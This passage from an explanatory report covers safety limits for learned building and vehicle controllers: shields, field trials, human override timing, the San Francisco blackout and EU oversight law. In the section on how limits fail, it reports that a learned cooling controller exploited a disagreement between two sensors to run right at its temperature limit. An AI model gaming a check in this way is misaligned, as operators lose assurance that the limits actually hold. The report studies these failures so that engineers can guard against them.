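The "max" makes large networks hard for solvers to check. Each unit that uses it has a bend, and a solver may have to consider both sides, so 300 units can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, though solvers can rule out most of them early. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. Later tools can handle far larger networks, but mainly for narrower questions, such as whether small changes to one image alter the network's output.

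Controllers in real buildings can be much larger than those aircraft networks. Google DeepMind tested a cooling controller in two buildings, and its design implies more than 6,000 units in each of its ten networks. The controller retrained these networks every day, so a proof about one day's networks would not have covered the next day's. A language model has vastly more units and accepts almost any text, so ranges are of very little use in predicting what it will request. For these systems, a filter that rejects any setting above 60 °C is easier to build and check.

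Verification-guided shielding, which *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* cites, combines the two approaches. Engineers use proofs to find the conditions in which a network is already safe, and the shield acts only in other conditions.

### What happened in real buildings

The DeepMind controller was the subject of Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. Google and DeepMind ran it with Trane, a building equipment company, on the machinery that chills water for air conditioning. Every five minutes it did the following:

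1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met 59 limits on the commands themselves, such as the allowed range for a chiller's temperature.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 measured quantities, such as the temperature of the chilled water.
3. The controller discarded any combination if the average prediction, plus the spread between the ten networks, crossed a limit. With a limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C), for example, a prediction of 44 °F passes if the spread is 0.8 °F but not if it is 1.5 °F.
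4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cases, it tried a promising but less certain one to learn from the result.

The buildings' existing rules ran the plant by default, and an operator had to flip a switch before the learned controller could take over. Control went back to the rules if the learned controller exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance, if it found no permitted action, or if either company's staff were uncomfortable with its choices. Unlike an ideal Simplex monitor, this arrangement could let the controller cross a limit before reacting, which is acceptable when the consequence is slightly warm water.

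Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the learned controller and the existing rules for three months at each site, and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at a university and about 13% less at a complex with shops and apartments. Both kept the measured quantities within their limits most of the time, and about equally often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly treats this as evidence from two live experiments rather than from a broad and lasting rollout.

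*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports another trial, in a working data centre. A controller trained on past operating records ran the cooling units' fans and valves for 2,000 hours in total. It saved 14–21% of the cooling energy without violating any limit.

The controller learned to maximise a score that included a penalty tied to the temperature limits. Before weighting, the penalty is close to zero when the air is 5 °C below the limit and about 5 when it is 5 °C above. The penalty discourages violations but cannot rule them out, because a large enough energy saving could outweigh it. The controller's record of no violations is encouraging, but even if every hour were independent, it would be compatible with a true rate of about one violation a month. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data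 Centers* (2026) cites work in which a controller that first imitated existing operation, and then had its unsafe actions corrected, caused far fewer overheating violations than one that relied on penalties.

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long test of a learning controller in an occupied house in Indiana. The study compared it with model predictive control, which uses a model of the house to plan the heating over the coming hours and replans at every step. Both controllers only adjusted the thermostat setting, while the manufacturer's software still ran the heat pump.

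| Trial | What enforced the limits | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| Two commercial cooling plants (Luo and colleagues) | Fixed limits on commands, predicted limits on measurements, existing rules as fallback | About 9% and 13% |
| Data centre (Zhan and colleagues) | Penalties in the training score | 14–21% |
| House, learning controller (Mulayim and colleagues) | Manufacturer's software below the thermostat setting | 20.9% (95% interval: 2.6–38.3%) |
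| House, model predictive control (Mulayim and colleagues) | The same | 18.1% (95% interval: 4.4–30.9%) |

Part of the saving in the house came from making it colder. The temperature averaged 18.3 °C under the learning controller, while the residents preferred 19.5 °C. After adjusting for indoor temperature, the savings were 8.0% for the learning controller and 11.3% for model predictive control, a difference that could be due to chance. The residents reported discomfort three times during the learning trial. Two of those times, the house was at 18 °C, the temperature they had asked for at that hour, so no limit based on their stated preference would have prevented those two complaints.

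Savings figures from other trials may be too high for a different reason. In *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) note that a cooler room draws heat from neighbouring rooms, which then need more heating. In their simulated example, the controlled quarter of a building appeared to save $1.83 over five days, but the rest cost $1.21 more to heat, so the whole building saved only $0.62. Of 80 field studies in commercial buildings, 46 controlled only part of a building, and none of these explicitly accounted for this heat transfer. The heat pump in the Indiana trial served the whole house, so the problem does not arise there. Trials also use different baselines and definitions of savings, so *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) warns against comparing their headline figures directly.

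These trials show that learned controllers can save energy under limits, but they are weaker evidence that the limits would hold in more dangerous systems. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) notes that safety-critical failures are rare in building automation because buildings change temperature slowly and already have interlocks and legal safeguards. A drone or a fast grid device leaves much less time to correct a mistake.

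### How limits fail

A safe set is only as reliable as the model used to compute it. If the inlet in Alshiekh and colleagues' tank delivered 3 litres a second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and make the tank overflow. The shield's guarantee explicitly does not cover behaviour that departs from the model.

A cautious design can compensate for modelling errors. With γ at 0.5, the barrier function keeps the other tank at or below 60 °C even if the heater is twice as strong as the model assumes. At 58 °C, for example, a permitted rise of 1 °C becomes 2 °C, which takes the tank exactly to the limit. With γ at 1, the filter would permit a rise of 2 °C at 58 °C, and a heater only 10% stronger than assumed would take the tank over the limit.

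A learned model is a risky basis for this kind of calculation. In the Indiana house, the controller's model drifted until it implied that sunshine cools a building. Mulayim and colleagues suggest that the causes were a lack of varied data and differences between the power the controller planned and the power the heat pump used. The controller still saved energy, but a filter built on that model would have predicted that a sunny room would cool when it was about to warm up.

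Faulty sensors are more dangerous than a moderately wrong heater model, because a more cautious γ doesn't correct for them. If the tank's thermometer reads 3 °C too low, the filter will let the water reach 63 °C whatever γ is. Luo and colleagues found sensors that drifted, got stuck or jumped. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main sensor. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F so that the main sensor would read 45 °F, the upper limit. This saved energy and stayed within the limit if the main sensor was accurate, but exceeded the limit if that sensor was reading low. A second sensor or a separate mechanical cut-out protects against such errors better than a more sophisticated filter.

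Limits can also be so cautious that they remove the benefit of a better controller. In the cooling trial, some limits stopped the learned controller from taking actions that the old rules took routinely, and the engineers relaxed those limits after talking with Trane. Relaxing limits is reasonable when experts review the changes, but each change lets the equipment run closer to dangerous conditions.

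Two sensible limits can conflict. In the cooling trial, the facility managers' limits sometimes left no permitted action, and control returned to the existing rules while engineers looked for the contradiction. The same could happen on the shared feeder. If a house needs 3 kW to keep its pipes from freezing but the power budget guarantees it only 2 kW, the two filters cannot both succeed. Guaranteeing every home 3 kW would solve this but leave only 40 kW to lend. Where there is no such solution, someone has to decide in advance which limit takes priority. *Assured autonomy* treats limits that cannot all be met as a reason to call for help, and an alert that identifies the conflicting limits makes the problem much easier to fix.

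The hardest case is a system without a safe fallback, such as a drone flying over a crowd, which can't be safely turned off the way a water heater can. The cooling plants had a good fallback because engineers added the learned controller to buildings that already worked without it. A building designed around an AI agent might have no conventional controls to return to, and a fallback that nobody has used for years may no longer match the equipment. Fallbacks can also cause trouble when many devices use them at once. If a shared fault turns off 10,000 heat pumps in the same minute, the load can surge when they restart unless random delays spread out the restarts.

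### Moving some of the assurance to run time

Many of these failures occur because engineers finalize a model before installation and the world then changes. Sifakis proposes that designers stop trying to guarantee everything at design time and leave part of that work to adaptive control. He divides a system's states into trustworthy states, fatal states from which it cannot recover, and flawed states from which it can recover if they are detected early enough. He counts a system as correct if it never enters a fatal state and always recovers from flawed states in time.

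An adaptive controller in his scheme has three functions. One chooses the current objective using a predictive model, another plans how to reach it, and the third learns from measurements and updates the model. For the hot-water tank, the learning function might detect that each kilowatt-hour warms the water more than it used to, perhaps because someone has installed a smaller tank, and tighten the barrier function to match.

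Sifakis prefers to prove predictable critical properties in advance and to monitor at run time those that depend on an uncertain environment. He also wants the basic mechanisms that carry out commands to be proved correct beforehand. He recommends accepting a crude response if it is fast, since a refined plan is useless once the system has reached a fatal state.

Sifakis's proposal is similar to the automotive safety standard ISO 21448, cited by Al-Refai and colleagues, which emphasises defining the conditions a system is designed for, detecting when it has left them and triggering a safe fallback. Sifakis presents an architecture but no experiment, and he leaves open how to make the monitoring and planning fast enough for systems with strict deadlines.

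The Indiana house also shows what can go wrong when a system updates its own model. An adaptive controller that wrongly inferred that sunshine cools a building could loosen the limits when it should tighten them. A safer controller would be free to tighten the limits but could loosen them only within a range that engineers had fixed in advance. In the tank, a mechanical cut-out at 65 °C could enforce the outer edge of that range without software.

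## Human intervention and the legal duty to allow it

Automatic limits handle the dangers that engineers foresaw. When two limits conflict, or an agent misreads a calendar, a person may have to step in. That person has to complete five steps:

1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Understand the problem well enough to choose a response.
3. Decide what to do, which may require someone else's permission.
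4. Reach a control point that works, such as a wall switch.
5. Have a physical effect, such as warming a room or stopping a car.

The intervention succeeds only if the five steps together take less time than the harm does.

### A cold house and a moving car

In the earlier example of an unheated house on a −10 °C night, an alarm at 5 °C leaves just under four hours before the house reaches freezing point. Suppose a heating agent has turned off the heat pump, and the family is out at dinner when the alarm sounds. One of them sees the alert after 30 minutes, spends 20 minutes working out that the heat pump is off and that the app can't restart it, and takes 5 minutes to decide to call a neighbour. The neighbour arrives an hour later and uses the wall switch. If the heat pump can add 3 °C an hour, the house starts to warm at once, almost two hours before it would have reached freezing point.

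If the same alarm goes off at 1:00 a.m. and nobody wakes up, the house reaches freezing point at about 4:50 a.m. An alarm set to 12 °C would have gone off at about 9:20 the evening before, while the family was still awake. But it would also go off whenever they deliberately let the house cool during a holiday, and people learn to ignore false alarms.

A car leaves far less time. At 50 km/h it covers 13.9 metres a second and needs about 14 metres to stop under firm braking. Suppose a remote operator is watching the video when an obstacle appears 40 metres ahead, and takes 1.5 seconds to notice it and brake. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the robotaxi company's median one-way delay between a car and its remote staff as about 150 milliseconds from US centres and 250 milliseconds from centres abroad. With the shorter delay in each direction, the car would stop about a metre before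 the obstacle, but with the longer delay it would hit the obstacle at about 17 km/h. Software in the car that reacted in 0.2 seconds would stop it within 17 metres.

Waymo's remote staff answer questions from a car's software, which can reject their advice. They don't watch the cars continuously or drive them. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven US companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found average one-way communication delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds among the companies that gave figures. Several companies said their cars are often designed to pull over or otherwise reduce the risk if they can't reach anyone in time.

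A remote assistant can also respond quickly but give the wrong advice. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The assistant completed every step in time but had misunderstood the situation, and the car's software did not reject the advice.

### What automation leaves to people

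*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people in process plants and aircraft cockpits struggle to take over from machines. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with the tasks that nobody could specify in advance, and those are often the hardest.

Automation also removes the practice that would prepare people for these tasks. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. After months of only watching, the expert may perform like a beginner. The operator then takes over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that later generations would lack those skills.

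Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who answers an alarm has had no such preparation, so they have to act on very little information or spend time gathering more.

Having a person watch the system all the time is not a realistic alternative. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

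Good automatic control can also hide a fault. If a heat pump slowly loses refrigerant, the thermostat runs it for longer and the rooms stay at 20 °C. The family finds out only when the weather is so cold that the pump can't keep up. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems also monitor unusual changes in the variables they control. A heating system would then track the pump's running time as well as the temperature.

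Her remedies depend on how fast the process is. Manual shutdown can work if the operator has several minutes to work out what is happening. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concludes that the process should not be built. For failures that develop less quickly, operators can gain time with responses they have practised often on a realistic simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommends teaching general strategies for those.

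The paper is a short review with no experiment, and the operators it discusses were trained professionals. Residents have had no training or simulator practice, and someone who has always left the heating to an agent may never have learned to run the heat pump by hand. Bainbridge's last irony is that the systems that least often need human help may require the most investment in training. This applies to homes too, where few residents would train to use a thermostat.

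### Living with a learning thermostat

In 2012, Rayoung Yang and Mark Newman studied what happens when households share control with a device that learns. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), they interviewed 23 people in 19 US households that had bought the Nest, the first mass-market American thermostat with machine learning. Ten households also kept a diary for three weeks and sent in pictures of their heating schedules and energy records.

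The Nest thermostat built a schedule from the temperature changes people made, and kept adapting it. If it detected no movement for about two hours, it treated the house as empty and let the temperature drift to a setting the owner had chosen for absences.

Most participants liked the device, mainly because the dial and the phone app were much easier to use than their old thermostats. They were divided on its learning feature, which nine said remembered their settings well enough and eight said did not work well. One man told the researchers, "I feel like I've lost control over it," after he turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter's visit and the thermostat treated the change as a new habit.

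The user of the learning thermostat could still change the temperature whenever he liked, but each command also served as training data, and he had no easy way to mark one as temporary. An override on a learning thermostat can therefore affect the temperature for weeks, not just until the next setting as it would on a simple one.

Participants also found it hard to tell what the device was doing. One was working at home when the house warmed to about 80 °F (27 °C) because the thermostat had registered it as empty. He switched the feature off, but walked past the sensor once an hour for the next six hours in case it was still on. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house. Another participant discovered that the feature had not worked for several days during the hottest week of the year. Owners could take days to notice a slow, low-stakes fault that they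 could have corrected in seconds.

One user adapted by erasing the thermostat's schedule and then limiting himself to three changes a day, so that it would learn less from him. Others checked the schedule regularly, but their interest faded once it seemed to have settled. Yang and Newman suggest letting users flag a change as an exception, and explaining the thermostat's behaviour in small pieces during normal use, because few people will study a thermostat for its own sake.

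The sample was small and consisted mostly of technically skilled men who had chosen to buy an expensive device. Less experienced users might have had more trouble, or might have changed the settings less and so disrupted the device less. The study had no comparison group and covered only the first version of the product. *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall* reports a later field trial that metered Washington State homes using the same brand from 2013 to 2015. Average indoor temperatures and heat pump running times fell, but savings varied widely between homes, and people moved their settings both up and down after installation. Residents thus kept intervening, but these measurements do not show how well they understood the results.

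### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and wait at the junction for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. The company had introduced the confirmations early on, when its fleet was smaller.

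Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's transport regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic signals fail; the cars have no notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
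| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up the recall |

The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of these, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to move it. Waymo points out that the count includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary traffic jams. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Since only 829 were in the area, that figure is probably a count of stops.

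The number of remote assistants that is enough on a normal day can be far too small in an outage. Waymo reported in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each car needed help once an hour on average and each request took 30 seconds, about 25 assistants would be busy at any moment. If the requests were also independent, the standard deviation would be only 5, so 70 assistants would almost never fall behind.

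Suppose a power cut leaves 800 of the cars among dark traffic signals, where each car needs a new confirmation after two minutes of driving. Seventy assistants can answer at most 140 requests a minute, so even if they ignored the rest of the fleet, each car would get an answer only every 5.7 minutes. It would drive for two of those minutes and stand still for 3.7, so about 520 cars would be waiting at any time. Cutting the wait to 30 seconds would take 160 assistants. The request rates here are invented, but Waymo describes this mechanism, and it resembles what happens when thousands of thermostats restart together.

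Stopping to ask is a sensible fallback for one car, but it blocks the streets when hundreds do it. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if they handle each request separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks. Adding staff would therefore not have helped a car that had lost its connection.

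Emergency workers on the street easily noticed and understood the problem, but they struggled to reach someone who could intervene. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold in at least one case. SFCTA reports that at least three of the cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

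Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. Reducing requests deals with the cause more directly than hiring does, provided the cars judge the junctions well without help. However, this measure is specific to power cuts, and an earthquake or a flood could make all the cars send requests about something else.

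### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, override its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or similar control. The EU postponed this duty in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, instead of August 2026 or August 2027.

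The table lists the main duties that affect connected devices. Its dates for the Machinery Regulation, the Data Act and the Cyber Resilience Act are those the EU set when it adopted or first corrected these laws.

| Law | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14, for uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components in the electricity supply | Effective human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
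| AI Act, Article 14, for certain regulated products, such as safety components of lifts | Effective human oversight | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times | 20 January 2027 |
| Data Act | New connected products must give users access to the data they generate | 12 September 2026 |
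| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers must provide security updates; where these install automatically, users must be able to opt out or postpone them | 11 December 2027 |

"Self-evolving behaviour" means that a machine's control logic can change after it leaves the factory, for example through learning. The 2026 regulation takes machinery out of the part of the AI Act where Article 14 applies directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from a French occupational-risk body, describes the Machinery Regulation as now the primary framework for AI with a safety function in machines. Cars also come under separate vehicle rules, so Article 14 would not apply directly to a robotaxi.

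Most home agents will probably fall outside Article 14 as well. The regulation narrows the meaning of "safety component" to AI whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It excludes AI intended solely for convenience, automation or better performance. An agent that schedules heating to save money would therefore not count as a safety component, even though its mistakes could let the pipes freeze. A program that limits load to protect the electricity supply might qualify.

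The rules also exempt high-risk systems that providers put on the market before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption is hard to apply to systems that are regularly retrained, because someone has to decide when a system has changed enough to lose it.

Where Article 14 does apply, it requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. It sets no response time and no ratio of staff to devices. A company could give every device a working stop function and still be unable to respond when hundreds need help at once. ISO's specification on controllability, described earlier, covers the time and cost of a handover in more detail, but it is voluntary. British charger rules give owners the narrower right to cancel a random delay. According to Markey's office,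 no US federal standard governs remote assistance for driverless cars.

### Records across several firms

Finding out why an intervention failed or came too late is hard when one decision passes through the products of several companies. Norval, Cobbe and Singh (2021), in *Towards an accountable Internet of Things*, propose making such systems reviewable. Companies would keep and disclose enough technical and organisational records for outsiders to work out what happened, who was involved and whether everyone met their legal duties.

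In the case of the house that went cold, the records might look like this:

| Time | Company | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 18:02:10 | Calendar service | Sent an entry, "Alps, all week", to the home agent |
| 18:02:14 | Agent supplier | Model version 4.1 concluded that the house was empty and requested "heating off" |
| 18:02:15 | Heat pump maker's cloud | Accepted the request; checked the user's permission but not the weather |
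| 18:02:17 | Heat pump | Switched off |

An investigator could see from four lines, without inspecting the language model's internals, that the heat pump worked as intended, that the agent misread the entry, and that no company checked the command against the forecast. Norval and colleagues argue that a simple account of which firm passed what to whom often shows where to look more closely. This works only if the companies' clocks agree and each record carries an identifier that links it to the next.

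Under the proposal, companies would log device behaviour and also record why they chose a supplier, how they tested a model and what risks they assessed. In the example, a note from the heat pump maker's design review might explain why its cloud never checks the weather. Norval and colleagues want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and understandable to the people who will use them, from a resident who needs one sentence of explanation to a court that may need the full log. Detailed logs reveal when a family is away, which is a reason to limit who can read them.

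Companies may not want to share incident data. At a hearing in January 2026, a Waymo representative declined to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). The company published the figure three weeks later, in response to written questions from the regulator. According to SFCTA, Waymo still declined at a city hearing in March to disclose how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Outsiders can therefore reconstruct the sequence of events, but not the full delay at each step. The Machinery Regulation is stricter within its own field, requiring software-based safety systems to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year so that authorities can request it.

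Complete records also don't give anyone the power to act on them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that failures can arise between different organisations' agents, where no single organisation has control. Their framework covers language-model agents run by organisations, but a house with equipment from four manufacturers has the same problem. The agent supplier can't change what the heat pump accepts, and the heat pump maker can't correct the agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems governed by one organisation, systems where several organisations have agreed on common rules, and open systems with no central authority. For the house, an agreement could name one company that must answer an alarm and is allowed to switch the heating back on.

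A review can prevent the next failure. The San Francisco inquiry led to public commitments and technical changes, but it came too late to help the ambulance that lost 40 minutes. Records help during an event only if they trigger an alert while there is still time to act. On the evening of the power cut, Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes after the surge in requests, and its new alert is meant to shorten that delay.
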